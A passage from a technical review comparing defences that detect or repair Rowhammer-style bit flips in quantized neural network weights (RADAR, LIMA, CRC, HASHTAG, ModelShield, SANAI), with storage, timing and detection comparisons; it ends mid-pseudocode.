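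On ResNet-18, LIMA detects 70.5% of bit flips with groups of about 144 weights, while RADAR detects about 95% with groups of 1,024. The attacks were similar in length, and two differences between the designs probably explain most of the gap.

One factor is the layout, because Hosseini and colleagues grouped neighbouring weights from the same row, without interleaving. If 13 flips fell evenly among ResNet-18's roughly 76,000 large groups, hardly any would share a group, yet the test missed 29.5% of them. Flips below the top two bits, which LIMA usually can't detect, made up less than 5% of the total across the three networks, so most of the missed flips must have shared a group with other flips.

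Rahaman and colleagues found this crowding in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Progressive bit search put 12 of its 100 flips into one group of 24 neighbouring weights. With 500 flips, the most crowded group received 14.

Crowding would also explain the results for VGG-16, where the detection rate was almost the same for small and medium groups. If several flips hit the same few neighbouring weights, even groups of nine weights may not separate them.

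RADAR and LIMA also check different bits of the sum. RADAR keeps the bits worth 256 and 128, while LIMA checks the bits worth 128 and 64 and discards anything above them. Two MSB flips in one group change the sum by 0 or 256, and neither change affects the bits LIMA checks. LIMA therefore misses every such pair, whereas RADAR catches about half of them. However, LIMA catches every lone b6 flip, while RADAR's two-bit signature misses some.

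LIMA could also form groups from weights spaced some distance apart. Hosseini and colleagues describe this option but expect it to make no noticeable difference to detection. That may be true of the attack-level rate, which was already 100%, but RADAR's tests and Rahaman and colleagues' counts both suggest that spacing the weights would raise the per-flip rate considerably.

### An independent test on graph networks

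Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (*Crossfire*, 2025) tested RADAR on graph neural networks, which process data made up of connected points. Their networks had five layers and 8-bit weights, and predicted the properties of molecules from six datasets. They set RADAR to use groups of 16 weights and two-bit signatures, then flipped up to 55 bits per attack. Some attacks chose the bits with ordinary progressive bit search, and others with a version designed for graph networks, which picks flips that make the network respond similarly to different molecules.

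RADAR detected nearly 100% of both kinds of attack when identifying one flip was enough to count, but it found a smaller share of the individual flips. Of the three defences Kummer and colleagues compared under the attack designed for graph networks, only their own found more than 90% of the flips. Even with groups of 16, RADAR can therefore miss many flips when an attack is long or selects its targets differently.

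### Flips that arrive one at a time

All these rates are for a check that runs after the attacker has made every flip. But a Rowhammer attack makes its flips gradually, and the one by Yao and colleagues averaged about five seconds per flip. RADAR runs at every inference, so on a busy system it would often catch an MSB flip before a second one could occur in the same group.

The system has to record that alarm, however, because if a later flip cancels the first one in the sum, the group will pass the next check with two corrupted weights. LIMA is more likely to miss such a pair when the user leaves a long interval between checks, because both flips can then occur before a check runs and raise no alarm.

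## Memory and time costs compared with CRC and hashing

Small groups catch more flips, but every group needs its own reference signature in protected memory. A network with W weights, groups of G weights and s bits per signature needs

```
signature storage in bits = s × W / G
```

Dividing the number of signature bits by 8 gives the size in bytes. RADAR's published figures fit the formula. ResNet-20 has about 268,000 weights, so two-bit signatures for groups of 8 take up about 67,000 bits, or 8.2 KB (1 KB is 1,024 bytes here). ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, and its signatures take up 5.6 KB with groups of 512. The signatures add 3.1% to the size of ResNet-20's 8-bit weights and 0.05% to the size of ResNet-18's. The mask keys for ResNet-18 add only 42 bytes, at 16 bits for each of its 21 layers.

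Error-correcting codes need far more memory. Rahaman and colleagues designed a conventional hardware checker that protects the top seven bits of every 16 weights with 14 check bits. For ResNet-18, it needs 1.22 MB, more than 200 times as much as RADAR. It can repair up to two wrong bits in each block, but with three wrong bits it makes a false repair about 47% of the time.

### Protected memory on current accelerators

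Storage grows in proportion to the number of weights. The table uses two-bit signatures and counts a million bytes to the megabyte.

| Weights | G = 128 | G = 512 | G = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 13.7 MB | 3.4 MB | 0.9 MB |
| 70 billion | 137 MB | 34 MB | 8.5 MB |
| 1 trillion | 1,953 MB | 488 MB | 122 MB |

Modern accelerators have enough on-chip memory for many of these sizes. The level-2 (L2) cache, the largest on a GPU, holds 126 MB in the Blackwell generation, according to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*. The older H100 has 50 MB and the A100 40 MB, according to Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*. Among Google's eighth-generation AI chips, the TPU 8t, for training, has 128 MB of on-chip memory and the TPU 8i, for running models, has 384 MB, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*.

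| Chip | On-chip memory | Share needed for 7 billion weights, G = 512 | Share needed for 70 billion weights, G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 40 MB | 9% | 85% |
| H100 | 50 MB | 7% | 68% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 126 MB | 3% | 27% |
| TPU 8t | 128 MB | 3% | 27% |
| TPU 8i | 384 MB | 1% | 9% |

Larger models run on several chips, each of which needs signatures only for its own share of the weights. A B200 has up to 180 GB of main memory. Even if 8-bit weights filled all of it, their signatures would take up 88 MB, or 70% of the L2 cache.

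A GPU's L2 cache isn't a safe place to store signatures permanently because it holds only temporary copies of data from DRAM. If the GPU drops a signature to make room and later reloads it, it gets whatever DRAM contains, including any flipped bits. A corrupted signature would raise a false alarm, and a system that zeroes flagged groups would erase 512 healthy weights. Programmers can ask the GPU to keep chosen data in the L2 cache, but this only gives the data priority, so the GPU can still drop it.

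GPU programs directly control a different on-chip memory, called shared memory. The B200 has up to 228 KB of it per processing unit. Signatures for 7 billion weights would fill the shared memory of 15 units, and signatures for 70 billion would fill that of 147. Shared memory also loses its contents when the group of threads using it finishes, so the GPU would have to keep fetching the signatures from DRAM.

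On the TPU 8i, signatures would compete with other data for on-chip memory. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google sized this memory for the KV cache, the intermediate results a language model keeps for text it has already processed.

To run RADAR on a large model, a defender therefore needs either a chip with memory reserved for signatures or a way to verify the DRAM copy before each use.

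### RADAR's running time

Li and colleagues timed RADAR in gem5, a computer hardware simulator. They simulated eight Arm Cortex-M4F microcontroller cores running at 1 GHz with a 32 KB first-level cache and a 64 KB second-level cache. Each network processed one image at a time.

| | ResNet-20, G = 8 | ResNet-18, G = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference without a check | 66.3 ms | 3.268 s |
| With RADAR, no interleaving | 68.7 ms (+3.56%) | 3.287 s (+0.58%) |
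| With RADAR and interleaving | 69.8 ms (+5.27%) | 3.328 s (+1.83%) |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues say that RADAR adds less than 1% to inference time. That figure holds only for ResNet-18 without interleaving, but the abstract's detection rate of 9.6 flips out of 10 comes from tests with interleaving. The figure in their conclusion, under 2%, is more useful. Interleaving accounts for about two-thirds of the time RADAR adds on ResNet-18.

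Small groups probably explain most of the higher overhead on ResNet-20. Inference took a similar time per weight on both networks, about 250 nanoseconds on ResNet-20 and 280 on ResNet-18. Without interleaving, the check took about 9 nanoseconds per weight on ResNet-20 but only 1.6 on ResNet-18. ResNet-20 used groups of 8 and ResNet-18 used groups of 512, so the processor extracted and compared 64 times as many signatures per weight on ResNet-20. If this accounts for the whole difference, each group takes about 60 nanoseconds and each weight another 1.5. Larger groups would then save time as well as memory, but increasing G beyond a few hundred would save little more time.

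The percentages may not apply to other hardware or other kinds of network. An image classifier uses most of its weights many times for each image, so checking each weight once adds little time. Li and colleagues expect the overhead to fall further when a network processes several images together. The overhead could be much higher on a processor that spends less time on each weight.

Liu and colleagues report timings on one GPU, an RTX 2080 Ti. ResNet-20 took 1.13 ms to process an input, and checking the weights of a random half of its neurons added 1.82 ms. Newer chips move weights much faster. NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU can read up to 22 terabytes per second from main memory. To keep pace at that speed, a check would have to add 22 trillion 8-bit weights every second.

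### CRC

Engineers often check data with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which treats the data as a binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and keeps the remainder. Li and colleagues compared RADAR with CRCs just long enough to detect any one or two flipped bits in a group. For a group of 512 weights, which contains 4,096 bits, this requires a 13-bit CRC.

| Check | ResNet-20, G = 8: storage | Added time | ResNet-18, G = 512: storage | Added time |
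|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 8.2 KB | 3.5 ms | 5.6 KB | 0.060 s |
| CRC (7 or 13 bits) | 28.7 KB | 17.9 ms | 36.4 KB | 0.317 s |

On ResNet-18, CRC-13 added 9.7% to inference time. Protecting only the MSBs would require a 10-bit CRC, which saves little because it still takes 0.315 s and 28.0 KB. The simulated cores have no CRC instruction, which may put CRC at a disadvantage. Many larger processors have one for 32-bit CRCs, but storing 32 bits per group would take 89 KB on ResNet-18.

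CRC-13 takes more time and storage than RADAR, but it provides a stronger check: it catches every pair of flips in a group, in any bit position, which RADAR does not. A CRC can match RADAR's storage by using larger groups. On ResNet-18, a 15-bit CRC on groups of 3,840 weights would need the same 5.6 KB and still detect every one- or two-bit error. But an alarm would then narrow the error down to only 3,840 weights instead of 512, and zeroing them all would do more damage. CRC also isn't designed to stop a deliberate attacker. An attacker who knew the grouping and the divisor could work out a set of three or more flips that leaves the remainder unchanged.

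### HASHTAG's layer hashes

In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar reduce an entire layer to a single byte with a Pearson hash. This uses a table T that contains the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. The program feeds in the layer's weights one at a time, in a secret order, and updates a running byte h for each weight x:

```
h = T[h XOR x]
```

XOR compares two bytes and writes a 1 wherever their bits differ. Any change to a single weight changes the final byte. If two or more weights change, the hash misses the attack with a probability of about 1/256.

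RADAR's chance of missing two randomly placed MSB flips is 1/(2N), where N is the number of groups in the layer. This is lower than the hash's chance of missing them in any layer with more than 128 groups. The hash is better at detecting flips in lower bits.

To save time, HASHTAG checks only the layers that seem most vulnerable. Javaheripi and Koushanfar estimate how much flipping each weight's sign would change the network's loss, average the five highest estimates in each layer, and select the layers with the highest averages. Each selected layer needs 257 bytes, 256 for the table and one for the hash.

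The HASHTAG paper reports that its method detects every flip on ResNet-18, using 1.8 KB of storage and adding 0.01% to the running time. It reports that RADAR detects 96.2% of flips, uses 5.6 KB and adds 1.83%. The paper concludes from the ratio of added times that HASHTAG is 183 times faster, but the comparison is weaker than it looks.

The times come from different hardware. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran HASHTAG on an embedded board's Arm Cortex-A57 processor and divided its running time by the network's inference time on the same processor. ResNet-18 took 20.9 s there, more than six times as long as in RADAR's simulation. Dividing RADAR's 60 ms by 20.9 s would give an overhead of 0.29% and reduce the claimed advantage from 183 times to about 29. On the board's GPU, ResNet-18 took 198.5 ms. Hashing just two layers took 0.7 ms, or 0.35% of that.

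HASHTAG also did less work, because it checked only seven of ResNet-18's 21 layers, while RADAR checked them all. Covering all 21 would take 5.3 KB with a separate table for each layer, which is almost as much as RADAR, or 277 bytes with one shared table. HASHTAG can therefore keep its storage advantage by sharing a table, but hashing the other 14 layers would add time.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar increased the number of checked layers until HASHTAG caught every flip in their attacks. The resulting 100% detection rate doesn't show that the same seven layers would catch every flip in a new attack.

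Detecting an attack requires checking fewer layers than detecting every flip. Across 50 attacks per network, checking two layers was enough to detect every attack on ResNet-18 or ResNet-20. Detecting every attack on MobileNetV2 required checking five layers, while checking three detected 96.2% of attacks. These results are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that no single layer received a flip in every attack, because each attack could still hit at least one of the checked layers. The targets depend on the attacker's data, so checking a fixed selection of layers can miss an attack.

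An attacker who knows which layers are checked can also avoid them. HASHTAG's threat model includes this knowledge, but Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested only an ordinary progressive bit search, which does not try to avoid the checked layers. Hashing every layer would prevent this evasion, and the hashes would still be compact, but a mismatch would identify only the affected layer. Zeroing a whole layer would usually ruin the network, so the defender would have to reload the weights, as Javaheripi and Koushanfar recommend.

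### ModelShield's hash tree

*ModelShield* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) hashes every layer on a GPU. It checks the weights after each inference, before returning the answer to the user, and reloads them if a hash doesn't match. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, was too slow for this, so *ModelShield* uses xxHash, which is faster but not cryptographically secure. It also splits each layer into chunks. The GPU hashes the chunks in parallel, then hashes the results together. For a layer of n blocks, about √n chunks is fastest. With 10,000 blocks, using 100 chunks reduces the number of consecutive steps from 9,999 to 198.

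| Network | Inference | SHA-256 | xxHash | xxHash with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 17.10 ms | 28.72 ms | 0.92 ms | 0.02 ms |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.51 ms | 74.29 ms | 12.52 ms | 0.19 ms |
| VGG-11 | 21.03 ms | 164.20 ms | 22.12 ms | 0.37 ms |

Guo and colleagues measured these times on a GTX 1080 Ti, processing one image at a time. They report that the tree version adds between 0.1% and 1.8% to inference time, although their 0.10% figure for MobileNetV2 should be about 1% (0.19 ms out of 19.51 ms). ModelShield therefore combines full coverage with high speed on a real GPU, but a failed hash identifies only the affected layer, and recovery has to wait for a clean copy of the weights.

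ModelShield also keeps its 64-bit hashes in ordinary memory beside the weights. Guo and colleagues argue that an attacker can't alter a hash to match the corrupted weights, because Rowhammer flips all the cells in a row in the same direction, while a new hash would need changes in both directions. They put the attacker's chance at 1 in 2¹²⁷ for SHA-256, and the same reasoning gives about 1 in 2 billion for a 64-bit hash. An attacker with a copy of the weights could try that many variations offline, but would still need to flip about 16 specific bits of the stored hash. Moving the hashes into protected memory would remove this risk and take little space, only 168 bytes for ResNet-18.

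### Choosing the group size

Li and colleagues plotted accuracy after recovery against signature storage to choose G, settling on 8 for ResNet-20 and 512 for ResNet-18. The procedure below adds a detection target and uses the formula for missed flips from the previous section.

1. **Signature length.** Use two bits per signature, or three if the attacker may avoid the MSB. Call this number s.
2. **Memory budget.** With B bytes of protected memory for W weights, G must be at least s × W / (8 × B).
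3. **Detection target.** Decide how many MSB flips, n, might hit one layer and what share of them, p, the check may miss. In a layer of L weights, G can be at most about 2 × p × L / (n − 1). This assumes that the flips land at random, so use interleaving and leave some margin.
4. **Recovery target.** Attack a copy of the network, zero the flagged groups and measure the accuracy. Repeat this with several group sizes and find the largest G that meets the target. Skip this step if an alarm will trigger a reload instead.
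5. **Choice.** Pick a G between the minimum from step 2 and the lower of the two maximums. Smaller groups improve detection and recovery, while larger ones save memory and time. If the minimum is above either maximum, find more protected memory, relax a target or reload the weights after an alarm.
6. **Timing.** Run the check on the actual hardware, with interleaving switched on. If it is too slow, try a larger G within the limits.

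If a defender has 16 KB of protected memory for ResNet-18 and uses two-bit signatures, the group size G must be at least 179. The defender expects up to four MSB flips in a layer and accepts missing 2% of them, so in a layer of 36,864 weights G can be at most 491. The defender also wants at least 64% accuracy after recovery from a ten-flip attack. In Li and colleagues' tests with interleaving, groups of 256 met that target but groups of 512 did not. A group size of 256 therefore meets all three requirements and uses 11.1 KB.

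ResNet-18's two smallest layers, with 9,408 and 8,192 weights, need groups of at most 125 and 109 weights, respectively, to meet the detection target. The defender could use groups of 64 for both layers, which would add only about 52 bytes.

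## Hiding the check inside the weights

RADAR needs protected memory for its signatures, and general-purpose chips have few safe places to keep them. A defender can instead store the check in the low-order bits of the weights, where changes have little effect on the network's output.

This idea is older than RADAR. *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019) uses the fact that more than 99% of the weights in some popular 8-bit classifiers have a magnitude below 64. In two's complement, b6 and b7 of such a weight are always equal, so b6 is free to hold something else. Seven free bits among eight neighbouring weights are enough for an error-correcting code that can repair one wrong bit in the eight weights. *Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reviews other designs that adjust the lowest bit of each weight to give the weight a fixed parity. These codes protect single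 weights or small blocks against random faults, whereas LIMA protects the sum of a whole group against an attacker.

### How LIMA embeds its check

In a LIMA-protected network, the top K bits of each group's sum equal its bottom K bits. Hosseini and colleagues set K to 2. The owner treats each group as follows before deploying the network:

1. Add up the weights and keep the lowest eight bits of the sum.
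2. Read the top two bits as a number M and the bottom two as a number L, each from 0 to 3.
3. Compute D = L − M. If D is 0, leave the group alone.
4. If D is 3, replace it with −1. If D is −3, replace it with 1. This saves changes, because L wraps around between 3 and 0.
5. If D is positive, pick D weights at random and lower each by 1. If D is negative, pick |D| weights and raise each by 1.
6. After a replacement in step 4, a carry may have changed M. If M and L still differ, move one more weight in the same direction.

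Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a 4-by-4 block of weights in which each row is a group.

| Weights | Sum | In binary | Change | New sum | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8, 7, 14, 8 | 21 | 00010101 | 7 becomes 6 | 20 | 00010100 |
| 103, 3, −13, 16 | 109 | 01101101 | None | 109 | 01101101 |
| −78, 2, 10, −2 | −68 | 10111100 | −78 becomes −77, 10 becomes 11 | −66 | 10111110 |
| 1, −3, −30, 0 | −32 | 11100000 | 1 becomes 0 | −33 | 11011111 |

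The last row shows why step 4 helps. Its sum starts with 11 and ends with 00, so raising the bottom bits to 11 would take three changes. Lowering the sum by 1 gives the same ending with one change. Step 6 matters for a sum such as −64, or 11000000. Lowering it by 1 gives 10111111, which changes the top bits too. Lowering it again gives 10111110, which passes, and no group needs more than two changes.

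The algorithm doesn't handle weights that are already at the limit of their range. A weight of 127 can't go up and a weight of −128 can't go down, so an implementer should have the program pick a different weight in those cases.

The bottom two bits of each sum now serve as a reference signature. If an attacker flips the MSB of 14 in the first row, the sum falls from 20 to −108, or 10010100. The top two bits are 10 but the bottom two are 00, so the group fails the check. Flipping b6 of the same weight gives 84, or 01010100, which also fails.

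Keeping the reference in the weights makes LIMA sensitive to harmless errors. Flipping b0 or b1 of a weight changes the bottom bits of the sum and almost always flags the group, although the flip barely affects the network. RADAR misses more than 99% of b0 flips, which is an advantage here. Hosseini and colleagues leave random faults out of their study, but if a defender zeroes flagged groups, a single random fault would wipe out a whole group.

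Hiding the check inside the weights also lets an attacker who has the weights test guesses at the grouping. Every group passes under the right grouping, but only about a quarter pass by chance under a wrong one. An attacker can't run this test against RADAR because its signatures never leave the chip.

### Why two bits, and what they cost

With K = 1, LIMA would protect only the sign bit. Hosseini and colleagues chose K = 2 because nearly all the flips they counted hit the top two bits. A larger K would protect more bits but alter more weights.

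If the bottom two bits of a group's sum are equally likely to take any of their four values, a quarter of the groups already pass the check, half need one weight altered and a quarter need two. The average is therefore one altered weight per group. By the same reasoning, the average would be half a weight per group for K = 1 and two for K = 3.

Hosseini and colleagues' counts for ResNet-18 agree with this. LIMA changed 11% of the weights with small groups, 2.8% with medium groups and 0.7% with large ones. That is about one weight in 9, 36 and 144, which are the group sizes they used for 3 × 3 filters.

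| Network | Accuracy without LIMA | Change with small groups (points) | Change with medium groups | Change with large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.30% | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.22% | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| VGG-16 | 90.88% | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.02 |

The largest accuracy loss is 0.42 percentage points, on GoogLeNet with small groups. VGG-16 shows no trend, and its differences amount to a few images out of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set.

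The loss is so small partly because the changes add an error that is smaller than, or close to, ordinary rounding error. Rounding a weight to the nearest step causes an average squared error of 1/12 of a squared step. Moving one weight in 144 by a full step adds 1/144, a twelfth as much. With groups of nine, the addition is 1/9, slightly more than the rounding error. A network that already loses accuracy from 8-bit rounding may therefore lose more with small groups than these three did.

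Embedding LIMA took between 15 and 150 seconds per network and needed neither retraining nor training data. It left the distribution of weight values almost unchanged, so an attacker can't spot LIMA from a histogram of the weights. It didn't make the networks harder to attack. ResNet-18 collapsed after an average of 12.0 flips without LIMA and 10.9 to 12.9 with it. LIMA did detect every attack in Hosseini and colleagues' tests, though not every flip.

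### Checking with ordinary layer operations

An AI accelerator spends most of its time on multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply inputs by weights and add up the products. LIMA uses the same operations to add up a group of weights. If the inputs multiplied by the group's weights are all 1 and every other input is 0, the output is the group's sum.

A filter that covers a 3 × 3 patch of an image in red, green and blue has 27 weights. Setting nine red inputs to 1 and all the green and blue inputs to 0 gives the sum of the filter's nine red weights. For a group that spans several colours, the program sets inputs to 1 in each of those colours. For a group smaller than nine weights, it shifts the filter so that only part of it overlaps the inputs set to 1.

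Software then reads each sum S from the layer's output and tests whether

floor(S/64) mod 4 = S mod 4

The left side is the top two bits and the right side is the bottom two. The program needs the exact integer sums, but many networks set negative outputs to zero before passing them on, which would destroy every negative sum. Each layer gets its own test inputs, so the hardware can check all the layers in parallel.

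The test inputs take the place of a real image, so LIMA checks between inferences. This leaves a gap that RADAR avoids by checking weights as they load. A processor could also apply LIMA's rule during loading, by adding up each group as the weights arrive from DRAM and comparing the top and bottom bits, but this would add work to every inference.

Lu and colleagues found another way to check during normal use. They adjust a layer's weight matrix H so that aᵀH = 0 for one or more chosen vectors a. The layer's output for any input x is y = Hx, so aᵀy = aᵀHx = 0. In their test on a handwritten-digit classifier, they made the last of 256 rows the negative of the sum of the other 255, so the layer's 256 outputs always added up to zero. A nonzero total reveals either a corrupted weight or an arithmetic error. The program then looks for the smallest set of weight changes that would explain it.

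Their method is designed for random hardware faults and for weights stored as real numbers. With 8-bit weights, the sum of 255 rows would often be too large to store in the last row.

### SANAI's repairing code

A failed LIMA check shows that a group has changed but not how to restore it. SANAI, which appeared in November 2026, hides enough information to repair the damaged bits. It protects the layers in which errors do the most harm and stores the check bits in the others, which Rahaman and colleagues call carriers. The owner prepares the network in four steps:

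1. **Rank the layers.** Flip 2% of the bits in one layer, measure the loss of accuracy, restore the layer and go on to the next. Protect the most fragile layers until they hold a chosen share of the weights.
2. **Shuffle.** Apply the keyed permutation to each protected layer's weights and cut the result into groups.
3. **Encode.** Take the top few bits of every weight in a group and compute parity bits from them with a BCH code, a standard type of error-correcting code. The protected bits and their parity bits form a codeword.
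4. **Hide.** Scramble the parity bits with the key and write them into the low-order bits of the carriers, starting with the least fragile layer.

To read the network back, the program uses the key to recover the parity bits and repairs any codeword with at most t wrong bits. Rahaman and colleagues use two versions of the code, which the table shows for the top four bits of each weight.

| | Light code | Strong code |
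|---|---|---|
| Weights per codeword | 24 | 12 |
| Protected bits | 96 | 48 |
| Parity bits | 32 | 88 |
| Wrong bits it can repair (t) | 4 | 12 |

Repair takes much more space than detection. LIMA uses two bits for a group of up to 147 weights, while the strong code uses 88 bits for 12 weights. Rahaman and colleagues calculate that the parity fits only if SANAI protects no more than about 48% of a network. If it protects more, the encoder puts the extra parity in the low-order bits of the protected layers.

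The 48% limit assumes that SANAI protects three bits per weight and hides five in each carrier weight. If each carrier weight hid only one bit, keeping the changes as small as LIMA's, the limit would be about 15%. Writing five bits, b4 to b0, can move a carrier weight by as many as 16 low-order steps, although Rahaman and colleagues say that embedding moves it by at most one. It is therefore surprising that the protected CIFAR networks matched the originals' accuracy to two decimal places.

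### The limit on flips per codeword

The permutation stops an attacker from overloading a chosen codeword. If the attacker makes F flips without knowing the key, and the protected layers contain M codewords, Rahaman and colleagues show that the expected number of flips in the worst-hit codeword is

O(F/M + log M / log log M)

The first term is the average number of flips per codeword, and the second allows for flips clustering by chance. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor.

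The paper's example uses 1,000 codewords and the light code, which can repair four errors per codeword. When neighbouring weights share a codeword, five well-placed flips can defeat it. With the permutation, treating the bound as an estimate gives about 3.6 errors in the worst-hit codeword after ten flips, and it takes around 400 flips to push that estimate above 4. The true risk is lower, since 400 flips falling at random among 1,000 codewords have only about a 6% chance of putting five or more in any one codeword.

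The strong code adds a guarantee that doesn't depend on the key. Each codeword covers 12 weights and can repair 12 errors. An attacker who flips only sign bits can cause at most one error per weight, so SANAI repairs any number of these flips in the protected layers.

### Tests on image classifiers

Rahaman and colleagues ran progressive bit search on ResNet-18 until it had flipped 500 bits. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 10.1%, about the same as random guessing. SANAI restored it to 94.9% with the light code, while protecting only 10% of the weights. Without the permutation, each codeword held neighbouring weights, and the same code left accuracy at 10.1%.

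Protecting a tenth of the weights worked because the search selected the most sensitive ones to flip. Depending on the network, 76% to 100% of its flips were in protected weights. On ImageNet, enough flips fell outside the protected layers to matter.

| Flips in ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | Accuracy, neighbouring weights | Accuracy, shuffled weights | Most errors in a codeword, neighbouring | Most errors, shuffled |
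|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 73.8% | 76.1% | 5 | 1 |
| 100 | 46.0% | 75.4% | 8 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.0% | 50.6% | 12 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 12 | 2 |

SANAI repaired every shuffled codeword in this test, even after 500 flips. Accuracy still collapsed because the search had also damaged the unprotected 90% of the network. The RADAR and LIMA tests on ResNet-18 usually used attacks of about a dozen flips, which fall near the top of the table, where both layouts do well.

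Compact networks were harder to protect. After 500 flips, even the strong code restored MobileNet-V2 to only 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and EfficientNet-B0 stayed at 10.3%. Against an attack that makes a network mistake one class for another, SANAI reduced the success rate from 93–98% to 0–8%.

Rahaman and colleagues also compared SANAI with earlier hidden codes, using bursts of errors that corrupted 6% of the bits, which in ResNet-18 would be more than five million flipped bits. Error rates this high are a concern for memory running at very low voltage. SANAI kept an average of 97% of the original accuracy, and the best earlier design kept 94%. The figures for the earlier designs come from another paper that used different copies of the networks, so the three-point gap means little.

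### Tests on language models

Rahaman and colleagues tested ten language models with between 82 million and 13 billion weights, using the strong code. Weight size was a poor guide to which layers needed protection. When they ranked the layers of Qwen2-0.5B by the size of their weights, SANAI left out the small attention layer that the attack targeted, and the model collapsed as if undefended. When they instead multiplied each weight by its gradient and added up the results, the ranking included that layer.

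With that ranking, they tried two published attacks. AttentionBreaker searches for a small set of sign bits that, when flipped, reduce a model's output to gibberish. SilentStriker keeps the text fluent but makes the answers worse. The scores below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Attack | Flips | Score after attack | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
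| Qwen2-0.5B | AttentionBreaker | 26 | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest-score sign bits | 500 | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Largest-score sign bits | 10 | 27.0% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Adaptive sign-bit attack | 1,174,405 | 23.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SilentStriker | 160 | 37.0% | 70.0% |

In each case, SANAI restored the original weights exactly. The adaptive attacker chose flips by their effect on the repaired model, but flipped only sign bits in protected layers, which the strong code can always repair.

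The share of weights protected matters more than the number of flips. Rahaman and colleagues repeated the ten-flip attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with fewer weights protected. At 10% and 20%, the attacked layer fell just outside the protected set and the score stayed at 27.0%. At 30%, SANAI repaired the model completely. The ranking depends only on the weights and their gradients, so an attacker with a copy of the model could reproduce it and choose targets outside the protected layers.

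An attacker who stays inside those layers has to put 13 errors into a codeword of 12 weights, which means flipping two or more bits in at least one weight. On Qwen2-0.5B, with neighbouring weights in each codeword, an attacker needed about 600 such flips to do as much damage as 26 did to the undefended model. With shuffled weights and no key, 1,300 flips had no effect after repair.

SANAI also tolerated random errors in the larger models. Rahaman and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 8% of the bits in the protected layers flipped, perplexity rose from 7.72 to 7.74 on Qwen2.5-7B, but from 42.9 to 1,909 on the much smaller GPT-2.

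### Errors in the carrier layers

Most of these results rest on the assumption that errors hit only the protected layers, not the carriers. Rahaman and colleagues consider this realistic for Rowhammer, but a Rowhammer attacker chooses which bits to flip and can target the carriers too.

They tested the assumption with random errors in every layer of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again using the strong code. Accuracy started at 95.1%.

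| Share of bits flipped | Shuffled parity | Parity in order | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 93.9% | 93.8% | 10.3% |
| 12% | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.8% |

Rahaman and colleagues attribute the 89.3% accuracy at a 12% error rate to shuffling, which spreads errors in the parity bits over many codewords. That explanation is incomplete, because shuffling can't reduce the average number of errors per codeword. A codeword with its parity exposed has 136 bits, so a 12% error rate produces about 16 errors on average, and the code can repair only 12. Most codewords should therefore have failed. The network may tolerate many of the remaining errors, but the paper's formula for the code doesn't predict such a high accuracy.

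The results were less favourable for language models. In the runs that measured exam scores, some of the parity had overflowed into the protected layers and was exposed to errors. The MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.9% to 70.1% with 3% of the bits flipped and to 51.9% with 6%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the drop to the overflow, because perplexity barely changed with 6% of the bits flipped in runs with clean carriers.

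All of these errors were random. Rahaman and colleagues report no test in which an attacker deliberately targets the carriers. No code protects the carriers' MSBs, and flipping one damages the network directly.

### The hardware checker

Running the full repair on every load would be slow, so Rahaman and colleagues designed a small circuit that only detects errors. It checks the weights as they move from memory to the processor, in blocks of 16 neighbours. The top seven bits of each weight provide 112 data bits, and the lowest bits of 14 of the weights hold the parity. The code detects any combination of one to four flips in a block, in any bit position. When a block fails the check, the circuit signals an error and software does the repair.

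Adding the circuit to the design of a small accelerator increased the logic area by 0.41% and dynamic power by 0.63%, and required no extra memory. It also caused no delay, but only because the accelerator doesn't stop for an alarm. A layer can therefore finish its calculation with corrupted weights before the software reacts, whereas RADAR checks the weights first. A circuit that repaired weights as they arrived would have needed a 140 KB buffer, as large as the test network. That network had only 140,384 weights, which were stored on the chip, so the test didn't involve DRAM.

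The circuit processes the weights in the order in which they arrive, so it XORs each parity bit with a secret key bit instead of using the secret permutation. An attacker can still forge the parity without the key, although Rahaman and colleagues state otherwise. In a BCH code, changing a given set of data bits always flips the same parity bits, regardless of the other data. An attacker can work out which parity bits these are and flip them in memory without knowing the key, because the key bits cancel out.

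The code protects the weights mainly by requiring extra flips to hide a change. The changed bits must themselves form a valid codeword, which has at least five ones, so hiding a single MSB flip takes at least four more flips in the same 16 weights. The Rowhammer attack by Yao and colleagues could not do that because it allowed only one flip per 4-kilobyte page.

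## Zeroing flagged groups and other ways to recover

A failed check shows which group has changed, but not which weight changed or its original value. The simplest response is to set every weight in the group to zero and continue running the network. RADAR does this during inference, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest it for LIMA when there is no time to reload the weights.

### The procedure

RADAR can repair the on-chip copy of a layer's weights before the layer uses it. With interleaving, the program has to map each group member back to its original position in the layer and write the zero there. Li and colleagues call this step de-interleaving. The pseudocode uses the same grouping as the signature calculation:

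```
each time a layer loads:
    fresh = signatures(loaded_weights, G, key)
    for k = 0 to N-1:
        if fresh[k] != reference[k]: bad[k] = true
        if bad[k]:
            for t = 0 to G-1:
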